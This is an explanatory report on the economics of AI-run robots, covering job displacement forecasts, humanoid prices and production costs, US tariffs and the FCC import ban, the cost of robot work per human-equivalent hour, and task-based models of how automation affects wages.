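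The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers in 55 economies for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*. From their answers, it forecast that by 2030 robots and automation would displace 5 million more jobs than they created, while AI and information processing would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. Managers know their own investment plans, but they answered before the VLAs of 2026 existed, and few people are good at predicting which jobs a new technology will create. The forecast for robots may well be too low.

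Job losses from VLA-run robots are still hard to find, mainly because so few of the robots are at work. GXO can't have lost many jobs to three Digits that together do one person's shift. The Wall Street Journal reported that some workers at Schaeffler moved to higher-level roles when Digit took over carrying bins. Alexander argues that the automation now reshaping payrolls consists of wheeled robots, robot arms and software, while humanoids are still mostly for show.

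Amazon's warehouses rely mainly on wheeled robots and arms. Documents obtained by The New York Times show that its automation team expected these robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Amazon employed almost 1.2 million people there when the team made that forecast. The company hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to that workforce, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and gave only one team's view. The documents describe plans, so they don't establish how many jobs the robots have removed.

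Avoided hiring is much harder to see than a layoff. If 400 of a warehouse's 1,000 workers leave each year and the company replaces only 300 of them, it has 10 per cent fewer workers after a year without dismissing anyone, so no one receives severance pay or appears in a count of layoffs. The hundred people who would have been hired lose out, and most will never know that a robot was the reason.

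## What do robots cost to buy, and why have prices fallen?

A new humanoid can now cost less than many used cars. Unitree, the Chinese company that sold the most humanoids in 2025, lists one at $4,900, while IDC's figures for early 2026 work out to an average of about $29,600 per humanoid. The cheapest models cost less partly because they lack features needed for housework and factory work, such as hands.

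### What the money buys

The R1 prices in the table come from Unitree's product page and exclude tax and shipping. The G1 EDU price is a quote MIT received for a research version of a robot slightly larger than the R1. NEO's price comes from 1X. Lacsina's *Meet NEO* gives its lifting capacity, and Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026) gives its running time.

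| Robot | Price | Maximum load | Time per charge | Hands | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | $4,900 (April 2026) | about 2 kg per arm | about 1 hour | None | Built in; owners can't program it |
| Unitree R1 | $5,900 (April 2026) | about 2 kg per arm | about 1 hour | None | Built in; owners can't program it |
| Unitree G1 EDU | $60,000 (December 2025) | about 3 kg per arm | 2 hours | One dexterous hand | Owners can program it |
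| 1X NEO | $20,000 or $499 a month (2026) | up to 68 kg | 4 hours | Two | Built in, with remote operators |

The standard R1's arm can support about two kilograms, but the robot has no fingers to grip objects. Its owner also can't install a VLA, because Unitree allows user programming only on the EDU version. RobotsAsia's *Unitree R1*, a reseller's page, lists some R1 EDU models at about 185,000 to 218,000 yuan ($27,000 to $32,000 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar), around five times the price of the standard R1. Unitree strongly advises individual buyers to understand the limitations of humanoids before buying one.

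NEO is the only robot in the table designed mainly for housework. According to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, it can't cook yet. Owners can schedule a remote operator from 1X for chores NEO hasn't learned, according to The Robot Report, so the price partly pays for human labour. Renting requires a six-month commitment, which costs $2,994. After 40 months, a renter has paid about as much as a buyer. The purchase price includes a three-year warranty, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, so buying costs less than renting only if the robot lasts at least a few months beyond its warranty. In mid-2026, 1X had not begun US deliveries.

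Robots without legs can be better value. The parts for an SO-101, the hobby arm in Yu and Qiu's tests, cost about $100 to $200. It has a simple gripper and free software, but it needs a power socket and lifts only a few hundred grams. The UR5e, the kind of arm that folded shirts for π0.7, lifts 5 kg and can run all day from the mains. Arms of that class typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, not including the gripper, cameras and VLA.

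Unitree also sells a two-armed robot on a fixed or wheeled base from $3,930, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026). Its battery lasts about an hour and a half, and owners can program it. It looks like a better buy than an R1 for someone who wants to train a VLA at home, although they would probably need the optional, faster computer.

A starting price isn't always for a whole robot. In June, UBTECH (2026) announced a series of humanoids starting at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600), but the series includes a model with only half a body, which is presumably the cheapest.

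### Falling prices and changing products

Industrial robots have the longest price record. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), used IFR data for six rich countries and found that the average price of a robot fell by about half between 1990 and 2005. Adjusted for quality, it fell by about four-fifths. Under this adjustment, a robot that costs the same as last year's but works twice as fast counts as half the price. But integration still makes up most of the cost of an installation. If the arm accounts for a quarter of that cost and its price halves, the total falls by only an eighth.

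The price record for humanoids is much shorter and harder to interpret. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* gives figures from the prospectus for Unitree's public share offering. The average price of the company's humanoids fell 72 per cent, from 593,400 yuan (about $87,000) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $24,000) in 2025.

But Unitree was selling different robots by then. In 2023 it sold just five humanoids, all full-size H1s, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The smaller G1 followed in 2024 and the R1 in 2025. SVConline's *Unitree Introducing* gives starting prices in July 2025 of $90,000 for the H1 and $16,000 for the G1. At those prices, if a company sells only H1s one year and nine G1s for every H1 the next, its average price falls 74 per cent, to $23,400, even though the price of each model stays the same.

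List prices for the same model have changed much less. The R1 cost $5,900 in both July 2025 and April 2026. The lower price of $4,900 is for the R1 Air, which has six fewer joints and one camera instead of two. NEO has stayed at $20,000 since its launch. The average price of Unitree's robot dogs, which the company has sold for longer, fell by about a fifth, from 38,600 yuan to 30,300.

The new models still benefit some buyers. A Unitree humanoid cost nearly $90,000 in 2023, so for anyone whose needs an R1 can meet, the price has fallen by more than 90 per cent. An R1 may well be good enough for a university that teaches students how robots walk, but it isn't for a family that wants its dishwasher emptied.

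The prospectus also makes it possible to separate the price of a robot from the cost of making it. Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after the direct costs of production. Unitree's gross margin on humanoids was 87.67 per cent in 2023 and 63.18 per cent in 2025, so the average production costs were

2023: 593,400 × (1 − 0.8767) ≈ 73,200 yuan

2025: 166,400 × (1 − 0.6318) ≈ 61,300 yuan

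Unitree's cost of making the average robot therefore fell by only 16 per cent, even though the average robot had become smaller. Nearly all of the 72 per cent fall in price came out of the company's gross profit per robot. The baseline of five robots is poor, since the first few units of any product have unusual costs and buyers. Even so, the fall in price is weak evidence that humanoids have become much cheaper to build.

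Prices could fall much further even if parts got no cheaper. If competition pushed Unitree's gross margin down to 30 per cent, a robot that costs 61,300 yuan to make would sell for about 87,500 yuan, 47 per cent less than the 2025 average price. But the margin also has to pay for research and marketing. In the first quarter of 2026, Unitree's sales grew, but its net income fell by 53 per cent from a year earlier as it spent more on both, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026).

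### Which parts can get cheaper?

Actuators, the units that move a humanoid's joints, usually make up the largest share of its parts cost. Each contains a motor, gears, bearings, a sensor that measures the joint's angle, and electronics that control the current. The prices of the two R1 models can be used to estimate what actuators cost. The R1 costs $1,000 more than the cheaper model and has six more joints and a second camera, so each extra joint adds at most about $170. At that rate, the R1's 26 joints would account for about $4,300 of its $5,900 price. This estimate is rough because companies don't set prices by counting parts, and a knee needs a stronger motor than a neck.

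Actuators should keep getting cheaper as volume grows. Ten thousand R1s need 260,000 actuators, enough to justify machines that wind and assemble motors automatically. Unitree designs its own motors and gears and uses the same technology in its robot dogs, of which it sold over 33,000 between 2023 and 2025. The cost of the copper and magnets in the motors is harder to reduce because it depends on world markets.

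Precision gears and screws are also hard to make cheaper. A robot's gears have to mesh with almost no slack, or the hand at the end of the arm will wobble. Some larger humanoids also use roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Grinding these parts to within a few thousandths of a millimetre is slow, and a factory needs roughly twice as many grinding machines to double its output.

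Hands may be the hardest part to make cheaply, because they fit many small motors, joints and touch sensors into very little space and take most of the impacts. In early 2025, a G1 cost $16,000 with three-fingered hands and $21,000 with five-fingered ones, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*. The $5,000 difference is almost the price of a whole R1. Higher production volume should eventually lower the cost of hands, but designs are still changing, so expensive moulds and tooling could become obsolete within a year.

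Cameras and batteries are already cheap because the phone and car industries buy so many. Battery cells cost roughly $100 per kilowatt-hour, so a pack that runs a small humanoid for a couple of hours needs about $100 worth of cells, plus a casing and electronics. Humanoid makers are small customers in both markets, so their growth will hardly affect these prices.

The same is true of computer chips, whose price depends much more on demand from data centres than on the number of robots. The R1 has only a basic processor, though a faster NVIDIA module is available on the EDU version. π0.7 runs on a data-centre processor, so if a robot had to carry enough computing power for such a model, its computer could easily cost more than an R1.

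China makes most of these parts, which helps explain why its robots are cheap. RobotsAsia reports that over 80 per cent of the R1's components come from Chinese suppliers, and that its designers saved money by using plastics and composites where the G1 has a metal frame. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* puts comparable foreign humanoids at between $30,000 and more than $130,000. Some of the price gap must reflect differences between the robots. But a company that can get a new gear from a local supplier in a day can also test and correct a design faster than one that must wait for a shipment.

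### The experience curve

In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Economists call this an experience curve. If the cost is C₀ when makers have produced N₀ units, and it falls by a fraction L with each doubling, then after N units it is

C = C₀ × (1 − L)^d, where d = log₂(N/N₀)

and d is the number of doublings. Unitree had sold about 5,900 humanoids by the end of 2025, at an average production cost of about $9,000 that year. Reaching a million would take 7.4 doublings. With a learning rate L of 15 per cent, the cost would fall to

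$9,000 × 0.85^7.4 ≈ $2,700

The cost depends heavily on the learning rate. It would be about $1,700 at a rate of 20 per cent and about $6,200 at 5 per cent.

Unitree's record doesn't settle which rate is right. Going from 5 robots to 5,900 took about 10.2 doublings. The average price fell at a rate of 12 per cent per doubling, but the average production cost fell at less than 2 per cent. A curve fitted to the prices therefore mostly measures the move to smaller robots and thinner margins, and neither can continue for long. A humanoid has to be tall enough to reach a kitchen counter, and a company can't sell at a loss for many years.

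Early doublings also come faster than later ones. Unitree could go from five robots to ten in a week, but going from 500,000 to a million would take a large factory and half a million more customers. A forecast that assumes the same percentage fall every year, rather than every doubling, will therefore be too optimistic once growth slows. But a new design could cut costs faster than the curve predicts, for example if somebody invents a cheap hand that works as well as today's expensive ones.

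### American tariffs and the ban on new models

Americans can't always buy robots at Chinese prices, because in July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned new models of foreign-made robots by adding them to its Covered List. The ban applies to every foreign country. It doesn't affect robots people already own, and shops can still import and sell models the agency had already authorised, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026).

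According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the rule applies to mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and have a network connection, including robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. Fixed industrial arms are exempt, so a workshop can still import a new model of arm. A mobile robot is also exempt if American-made components account for more than 65 per cent of its value, a threshold that rises to 70 per cent in 2029. An American company that buys its motors and gears from China could find this threshold difficult to meet.

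A foreign maker can also apply to the Department of War for approval of a new model. It has to commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup*. Models already on sale can receive certain software updates, but a maker needs a waiver to sell them to Americans with changed hardware, such as a better hand. The FCC granted the first of these waivers in October.

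Robots that can still enter the United States face several tariffs at once. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled in *The tariff classification of robotic platforms from China* (2025) that humanoids from the Chinese company AgiBot were subject to a general duty of 2.5 per cent and another 25 per cent under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. It also applied two emergency tariffs of 10 per cent each, which the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. Since 24 July, most Chinese goods have faced a further 12.5 per cent under Section 301, according to China Briefing.

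If the same duties apply to an R1, and customs officials value it at its list price, they add up as follows.

| Duty | Rate | Cost on a $5,900 robot |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | 2.5% | $148 |
| Older Section 301 tariff | 25% | $1,475 |
| Section 301 tariff from July 2026 | 12.5% | $738 |
| Total | 40% | $2,360 |

The buyer would pay $8,260 before shipping and sales tax. The 2025 ruling also put a 50 per cent duty on the value of the robot's aluminium, which could change the total somewhat.

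In late November, the US Trade Representative proposed another tariff on Chinese goods, of 20 per cent, in response to excess factory capacity, as China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reports. It could take effect in January, according to Almazora's *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (2026). How much it would add to the cost of a robot depends on how it combines with the July tariff. Zhao Wei, an economist cited in Newtalk's *美301產能過剩關稅影響 中國實際稅率可能升至25%* (2026), assumes in his estimate that the newer tariffs together will not exceed 20 per cent. In that case, the new tariff would add 7.5 percentage points, or about $440 on an R1. If the full 20 per cent came on top of the July tariff, it would add $1,180.

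President Trump has also used a different law, Section 232, to declare that robot imports threaten national security. His proclamation of 28 October ordered trade talks but set no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026). Officials have until late April 2027, 180 days after the proclamation, to report, and tariffs could follow.

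A tariff doesn't always raise the shop price by the same percentage. The importer pays it on the value declared at the border, which for a retailer is the wholesale price. If a shop imports a robot for $4,000 and sells it for $5,900, a 40 per cent tariff costs $1,600, rather than the $2,360 it would cost if charged on the shop price. A maker with a gross margin of 63 per cent could also absorb part of the tariff to keep its customers, though it has less reason to if the FCC has already kept out its newer competitors.

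For ordinary American buyers, the ban will probably matter more than the tariffs over time. Even with a 40 per cent tariff, they still benefit when a Chinese robot halves in price. But if a new $6,000 model with good hands goes on sale in Shenzhen in 2028 and can't get approval, they will have to choose between an old model without hands and an American robot at whatever price its maker charges.

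## When is an hour of robot work cheaper than an hour of human work?

A robot is cheaper than a worker if the same amount of finished work costs less, which depends on much more than the purchase price. A human-equivalent hour is as much robot running time as it takes to do what a person does in one hour. If a robot works at half a person's pace, a human-equivalent hour takes two hours of running. Its cost is

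C = [ (P/L + M + S + E) / H + W ] / q

P is the robot's purchase price and L is its lifespan in years, so P/L is the purchase cost per year. M, S and E are the yearly costs of maintenance, software and energy. H is the number of hours the robot works per year, W is the cost of human supervision per hour of robot work, and q is the robot's output relative to a person's, counting only work done correctly.

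### A worked case

The average humanoid robot cost $29,600 in early 2026. This example assumes that a robot bought at that price lasts three years, needs maintenance costing 10 per cent of its price each year, and works 4,000 hours a year, in two eight-hour shifts on 250 days. It also assumes that the robot gets half as much done per hour as a person, and that one supervisor, who costs the employer $30 an hour, looks after five robots.

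The purchase costs $9,867 a year and maintenance $2,960, which together come to $3.21 per working hour. Supervision adds $6. Leaving out energy and software,

C = ($3.21 + $6.00) / 0.5 ≈ $18.40

Energy adds little to the cost of an hour of robot work. Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that Tesla's Optimus uses about three cents' worth of electricity an hour.

| Change to the worked case | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
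|---|---|
| None | $18.40 |
| Purchase price halves | $15.20 |
| Robot and maintenance are free | $12.00 |
| One supervisor for 20 robots | $9.40 |
| Robot works at a person's pace | $9.20 |
| One supervisor for each robot | $66.40 |

Autonomy and speed can matter more than the price of the hardware. Halving the robot's price saves only $3.20, because supervision makes up about two-thirds of the cost, while doubling its speed saves $9.20. If every robot needs its own supervisor, a robot costs more than twice as much as a $30-an-hour worker.

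Estimates of supervision costs vary widely. General Robots, a robotics newsletter, suggests that 20 robots would take up a tenth of one person's time, and estimates supervision at $2,000 per robot per year. In the worked case, supervision costs $24,000.

The case also assumes that $29,600 buys a robot with usable hands, which it often doesn't.

### Fitting the robot in and paying for its mistakes

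Two more costs belong in the formula. One is the initial cost of fitting the robot into the workplace, I, which the employer can spread over the robot's life like the purchase price. The other is the hourly cost of failures, F:

C = [ ((P + I)/L + M + S + E) / H + W + F ] / q

Agility charges $20,000 to deploy a Digit that a customer has bought. The same fee would add $3.33 to the hourly cost in the worked case. But integration often costs more than the robot, and if it cost three times as much as the robot, it would add $14.80 an hour.

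According to Sellers, employers pay Agility about $500,000 extra to test Digit in their own operations. That fee would add 83 cents to the cost of each human-equivalent hour if a company went on to use 100 robots like the one in the worked case, or $83 if it used only one.

F should include only the failures that the supervisor doesn't fix, since the formula already counts the supervisor's time. Suppose the robot packs 30 items an hour and gets 4 per cent wrong. If one mistake in ten reaches a customer and costs $20 to put right, failures cost $2.40 per running hour, or $4.80 per human-equivalent hour, which is more than halving the robot's price would save.

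### What employers pay for Digit

The best public price data for a working humanoid comes from Agility's filings with the US financial regulator. A customer can buy the newest Digit for about $200,000, plus a deployment fee and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which comes to $400,000 over the five years Agility expects the robot to last. Crowe reports that renting costs $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for deployment, or $535,000 over five years. These are planning figures, but *The $8,500 Question* (Sankar, 2026), an analysis by a venture capital firm, reports that one investor paid about $210,000 each for five robots.

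The table spreads these costs over different working years. The last column also applies the worked case's assumptions that each robot produces half as much as a person and that one person supervises five robots.

| Hours worked a year | Bought, per running hour | Rented, per running hour | Bought, per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | $54 | $92 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | $27 | $52 |
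| 6,200 (Agility's plan) | $13 | $17 | $38 |

Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. Chaddha and Minevich (2026) calculate in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* that a Digit becomes cheaper than that worker once it works more than about 2,700 hours a year. Sankar puts American warehouse labour at $24 to $28 an hour, and finds that a rented Digit matches that cost if it works 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts. Both calculations assume that the robot works as fast as a person and needs no supervision. If a bought Digit working two shifts needed a fifth of a supervisor's time, it would have to reach about 85 per cent of a person's output to match the $30.50 worker on cost.

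Agility also advertises that the robot pays for itself in 1.1 years. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) explains that this figure assumes 120 hours of work a week and compares only the $200,000 price with the wages saved. Including deployment, software and maintenance raises the payback time to about 1.4 years. If the robot had half a person's output and needed the shared supervisor, the payback time would be about ten years, twice as long as Agility expects the robot to last.

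Digits have probably worked far fewer hours than this so far. Agility reports 65,000 hours across nine sites, and 钛媒体 assumes that each site has run three to five robots for one to two years. That gives 720 to 2,400 hours per robot per year, so the typical Digit may not have worked even one full shift a day. The number of robots is a guess, but the result is consistent with what GXO has admitted, that its humanoids don't yet earn a return.

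Daily rental rates are much higher, but they are mostly for a different service. A Guizhou company quoted by China Daily (2026) charges 4,000 yuan (about $590) a day for a Unitree or AgiBot humanoid, including an operator and safety staff. During the Spring Festivals of 2024 and 2025, such robots cost over 10,000 yuan a day. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (2025) gives a price of about 3,000 yuan a day for the basic humanoid, which can wave, walk and shake hands, and 5,000 for one that dances. China Daily reports that daily rents reach €2,000 to €3,000 in Europe and $6,000 in North America.

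The Guizhou robot rents for 4,000 yuan per eight-hour day, or about $74 an hour, much more than a Chinese factory worker costs. Manila Bulletin's *Short term rental boom puts humanoid robots to work on short gigs* (2026) says most clients pay this because they want an impressive machine for an important event. The fall in rents is therefore better evidence about the supply of dancing robots than about the cost of labour.

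### Speed, charging and wear

A robot may produce less than half as much per hour as a person on many tasks. *Where autonomy works*, a review by the research group Epoch AI of robots' performance on a range of jobs, finds that they are typically three to ten times slower than people. Figure's humanoid was about four times slower than a person at sorting parcels in an hour-long demonstration. Purpose-built machines are faster. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks goods, works at close to human speed.

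Epoch AI argues that long hours can compensate for a robot's slowness, since it can work 20 hours a day. Long hours do lower the machine's cost per hour, but they don't lower the hourly cost of supervision, which the employer pays for as long as the robot runs. If the robot in the worked case were four times slower than a person but ran 7,000 hours a year, its purchase and maintenance would cost $1.83 an hour. With supervision at $6 an hour, the four robot hours needed to do one hour of human work would still cost about $31.

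Speed can improve quickly on a single task. Huxiu reports that robots from the Chinese company RobotEra handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests, but only about 100 at a China Post centre in Shenzhen, which had dim light, soft bags and odd-shaped packages. Engineers worked alongside the robots at night, and after about six months they reached 1,200 an hour, compared with an average of just over 1,000 for people there. Under the worked case's other assumptions, going from 100 to 1,200 parcels an hour would cut the cost of a human-equivalent hour from about $92 to less than $8.

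The cost of integrating the robots includes the engineers' time. If three engineers at $60,000 a year each spent six months on the six robots in Shenzhen, their time would add $1.25 to the cost of each hour a robot runs over three years. The engineering cost per robot falls if the same improvements work at other centres, and RobotEra had over 100 robots at more than ten centres by the end of May.

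Charging limits how many hours a robot can work. Digit 4 runs for about four hours and then needs about two to charge, so it can work at most 16 hours a day. The two-shift case therefore assumes that it stops only to charge. Black (2026) reports in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, which would allow almost 22 hours of work a day. Battery life should then matter less than whether the employer has enough work for the robot at night.

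Service life is harder to establish because the robots are new. Agility wrote off $2.8 million of equipment in 2025, when its equipment was mostly deployed robots. Sankar reads this as a sign that older Digits went out of use before their five years were up, although the filing doesn't list the equipment. A robot can also become obsolete while it still works. If the robot in the worked case lasted only one year, a human-equivalent hour would cost $28.30, nearly as much as an hour of the worker's time.

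### High wages and low wages

Higher wages make robots more attractive, but they also make supervisors more expensive. Suppose workers and supervisors both cost w an hour, each supervisor looks after n robots, and the machine itself costs m per running hour. The robot is cheaper than a worker when (m + w/n)/q is less than w, which means

w > m / (q − 1/n)

In the worked case, m is $3.21, q is 0.5 and n is 5, so the break-even wage is about $10.70 an hour. At a wage of $30 an hour, the robot saves the employer almost 40 per cent. Live in the Future, a website on labour and AI, puts Chinese manufacturing labour at $4 to $6 an hour. At a wage of $5, supervision costs only $1 per robot-hour, but a human-equivalent hour of robot work still costs $8.40, two-thirds more than the worker's wage.

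The same robot can therefore pay off in Ohio but not in Guangxi. With one supervisor for five robots, it must produce about 31 per cent of a person's output to break even where a worker costs $30 an hour, and 84 per cent where a worker costs $5. Even if American tariffs raised the cost of the robot and its maintenance by 40 per cent, the break-even wage would be about $15, still well below what an American warehouse worker costs.

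The formula works only if q is greater than 1/n. If one person supervises two robots and each robot does half as much work as a person, the two robots replace one worker but need one supervisor, so they wouldn't be worthwhile at any wage, even if they were free.

Remote supervision can make robot work cheaper because supervisors can work from places with lower wages. The operators in Manila each look after about 50 shelf-stacking robots, which comes to around four cents per robot-hour if they work 160 hours a month. At that rate, the robot in the worked case would cost about $6.50 per human-equivalent hour, close to the top of the Chinese range. This assumes each robot rarely needs help.

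### Forecasts of a dollar an hour or less

Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for humanoid robots priced at $20,000 to $30,000. Chaddha and Minevich point out that this covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but excludes the price of the robot. Spreading the price of a $25,000 robot over three years of two-shift work would add about $2.10 an hour, roughly doubling the hourly cost.

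Longer-term forecasts are much lower. RethinkX's *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots* predicts that humanoid robot work will cost less than $10 an hour when the robots enter the market, less than $1 before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045. It assumes that a robot will work about 7,000 hours a year, over three times as many as a person.

For a similar estimate, Todd starts with a $100,000 humanoid and production of 10,000 a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, would bring the cost to about $10,000. A humanoid uses about a tenth of the materials in a car, so Todd thinks $1,000 might eventually be possible. He doubles that to $2,000 in case parts for fine movement stay expensive.

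If the robot runs day and night for three years, the hardware costs 8 to 40 cents an hour, and maintenance roughly doubles that. Todd estimates that running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but that this cost would become negligible within six years if it keeps falling by two-thirds every year. He concludes that a robot will eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, and perhaps less than 20 cents.

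Unitree's record doesn't settle the learning rate, and Agility's parts costs are rising for now, from about $125,000 for Digit 4 to about $150,000 for Digit 5, which has more sensors and safety computing, according to 钛媒体. Agility expects the parts for each robot to cost $75,000 at 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000. Costs would then fall about 24 per cent each time yearly output doubled, even faster than Todd assumes, but the company has barely started building Digit 5.

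A more basic objection is that these forecasts give the cost of running a robot rather than the cost of getting a person's work done. Todd says he is considering robots that can truly substitute for people. If robots still worked at half a person's speed, and five of them shared a supervisor who cost $30 an hour, a robot that cost $1 an hour would do an hour of human work for $14. Cutting the robot's cost to 20 cents an hour would reduce that only to $12.40.

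The same assumptions explain some very short payback times. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, replacing labor paid at $30 an hour. The robot in the worked example costs almost the same but would take nearly 11 months to pay for itself.

### How fast could production grow?

Todd also argues that car factories could switch to making robots, much as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each. If half of that capacity, measured by weight, went into 80 kg robots, factories could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years. Without converting car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would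 take about 17 years even if production doubled every year, although he expects advanced AI to help build new factories faster.

Weight is a crude way to compare cars with humanoid robots. Most of a car's weight is in its body, engine and wheels, whereas a humanoid needs dozens of precise actuators, and a press that stamps car doors can't grind gears for them. A reader whose comment Todd reproduces makes a related objection, that the supply and movement of materials usually limit production more than factories do. Todd accepts that a shortage of a particular part, such as a sensor, could limit robot production.

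A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years. The participant compares robots to Waymo's self-driving cars, which work but will take years to spread because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time. IDC's forecast suggests a similar pace. If makers ship 750,000 humanoids in 2030 and double their output every year, they will reach a billion a year in about 2040.

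Factories can also expand faster than useful demand. Black compares the 10,000 Digit robots a year that Agility's Oregon factory is designed to make with the roughly 37,000 industrial robots of all kinds that American companies install annually. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* reports that government funding and investment in manufacturing in China are already outpacing the robots' abilities. Black also cites a McKinsey estimate that humanoids must cost $20,000 to $50,000 to compete with human labour. The average price was already in that range in early 2026, so a low price alone isn't enough.

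## Does economic theory say cheap robots raise or lower wages?

If a robot can do a job for $18 that would cost $30 from a person, an employer has a good reason to buy the robot. The effect on wages is harder to work out when thousands of employers do this, because their purchases remove jobs, lower prices and create demand for more robots all at once. In some economic models that combine these effects, every worker ends up with higher pay, and in others nearly every later generation ends up worse off. The models differ mostly in how they treat saving, competition and scarce resources, and only partly in what robots can do.

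### Wages when robots take over tasks

Economists used to treat new technology as something that made workers or machines more productive at everything they did. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) instead divides production into tasks. For a smartphone, these include designing it, producing the chip, assembling the parts and shipping it to a shop. Employers give each task to the worker or machine that does it at the lowest cost.

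In a simple version of the model, production needs many equally important tasks. Robots do a share I of them and people do the rest. With K robots and L workers, output is

Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1−I))^(1−I)

K/I is the number of robots available for each robot task, and L/(1−I) is the number of workers for each human task. If competing employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, the wage is

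w = (1−I)Y/L

and workers as a group receive a share 1−I of all income, which is the labour share.

Suppose there is one unit of labour (say, a million workers) and 1.5 units of robots, and that the robots do 40 per cent of the tasks. A new VLA then lets the same robots pack boxes and load machines, so their share of the tasks rises to 50 per cent.

| | Robots' share of tasks | Robots | Output | Wage | Rental price of a robot | Labour share |
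|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 1.5 | 2.31 | 1.38 | 0.615 | 60% |
| Robots take more tasks | 50% | 1.5 | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0.816 | 50% |
| Investors build more robots | 50% | 2.65 | 3.25 | 1.63 | 0.615 | 50% |

In the second row, output is 6 per cent higher, which is the productivity effect. But workers now receive half of that output instead of 60 per cent. This displacement effect would cut the wage by a sixth if output stayed the same. Together, the two effects reduce the wage by about 11 per cent.

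The productivity effect is larger when robots save more money. If R is the rental price of a robot, a small increase in the robots' share of tasks raises the wage at once only if

ln(w/R) > 1/(1−I)

When robots do 40 per cent of the tasks, a worker therefore has to cost at least 5.3 times as much as a robot doing the same work for the average wage to rise immediately. In the example, the worker costs 2.25 times as much. The humanoid in the earlier cost calculation did an hour of human work for $18.40, compared with $30 for a person, a ratio of 1.6. A robot that is only slightly cheaper than a worker is the worst kind for wages, because workers lose the task while costs hardly fall. At $5 an hour, the same robot would raise the average wage immediately, because a worker would cost six times as much.

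Better software and cheaper hardware can therefore have opposite effects on pay. A VLA that can do new jobs raises I. If robots get cheaper but still do the same jobs, employers buy more of them, which raises K. Doubling the number of robots in the first row, without giving them new tasks, would raise the wage from 1.38 to 1.83. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) find in *Tasks At Work* that better machines always raise wages if they only do tasks that machines were already doing.

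They also warn that a tool can make workers more productive without helping them. Remote operators, for example, could earn less if better software lets each one look after more robots and customers don't want many more hours of robot work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo consider the new-task effect the more powerful force against displacement, but nothing in their model guarantees that enough new tasks will appear. Many displaced workers will look for other work they can already do. A warehouse packer who becomes a cleaner competes with existing cleaners, so robots that replace packers can also lower cleaners' pay.

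In the last row of the table, investors respond to the robots' new abilities by building more of them. A robot that can do more jobs is worth more, so its rental price has risen from 0.615 to 0.816. If building and financing one still costs 0.615, investors can profit by adding robots until there are 2.65 units and the rental price is back to 0.615. The extra robots raise output so much that the wage reaches 1.63, 18 per cent more than at the start, even though workers still receive only half of all income.

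Under competition, the cost of producing one unit of output has to equal its price, which is 1 in this model. This gives the long-run wage as

w = R^(−I/(1−I))

If the rental price R falls by half, to about 0.31, the wage doubles to 3.25 with robots still doing half the tasks. If robots instead do 90 per cent of the tasks at the original rental price, the formula gives a wage of about 80. This figure shows how much the optimistic result depends on investors being able to build as many robots as they like without the cost rising, though it isn't a sensible forecast.

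### Who gets the extra output?

Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that average wages rise under much more general conditions. They don't need to assume that robots help workers, or that any particular share of tasks stays with people. Their argument is easiest to follow with one kind of worker and one kind of good, which people can either consume or use as a machine. Total wages are what remains after paying for the machines:

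wL = F − (r + δ)K

Here F is output minus the cost of materials, r is the interest rate and δ is the fraction of a machine's value lost to wear each year. Suppose a new technology increases output. Investors in new machines earn only enough to cover their costs, because competitors would build more machines if they earned any more. Owners of old machines can't charge more than owners of new ones. The remaining gain has to go to workers, because more machines can be built but the number of workers is fixed.

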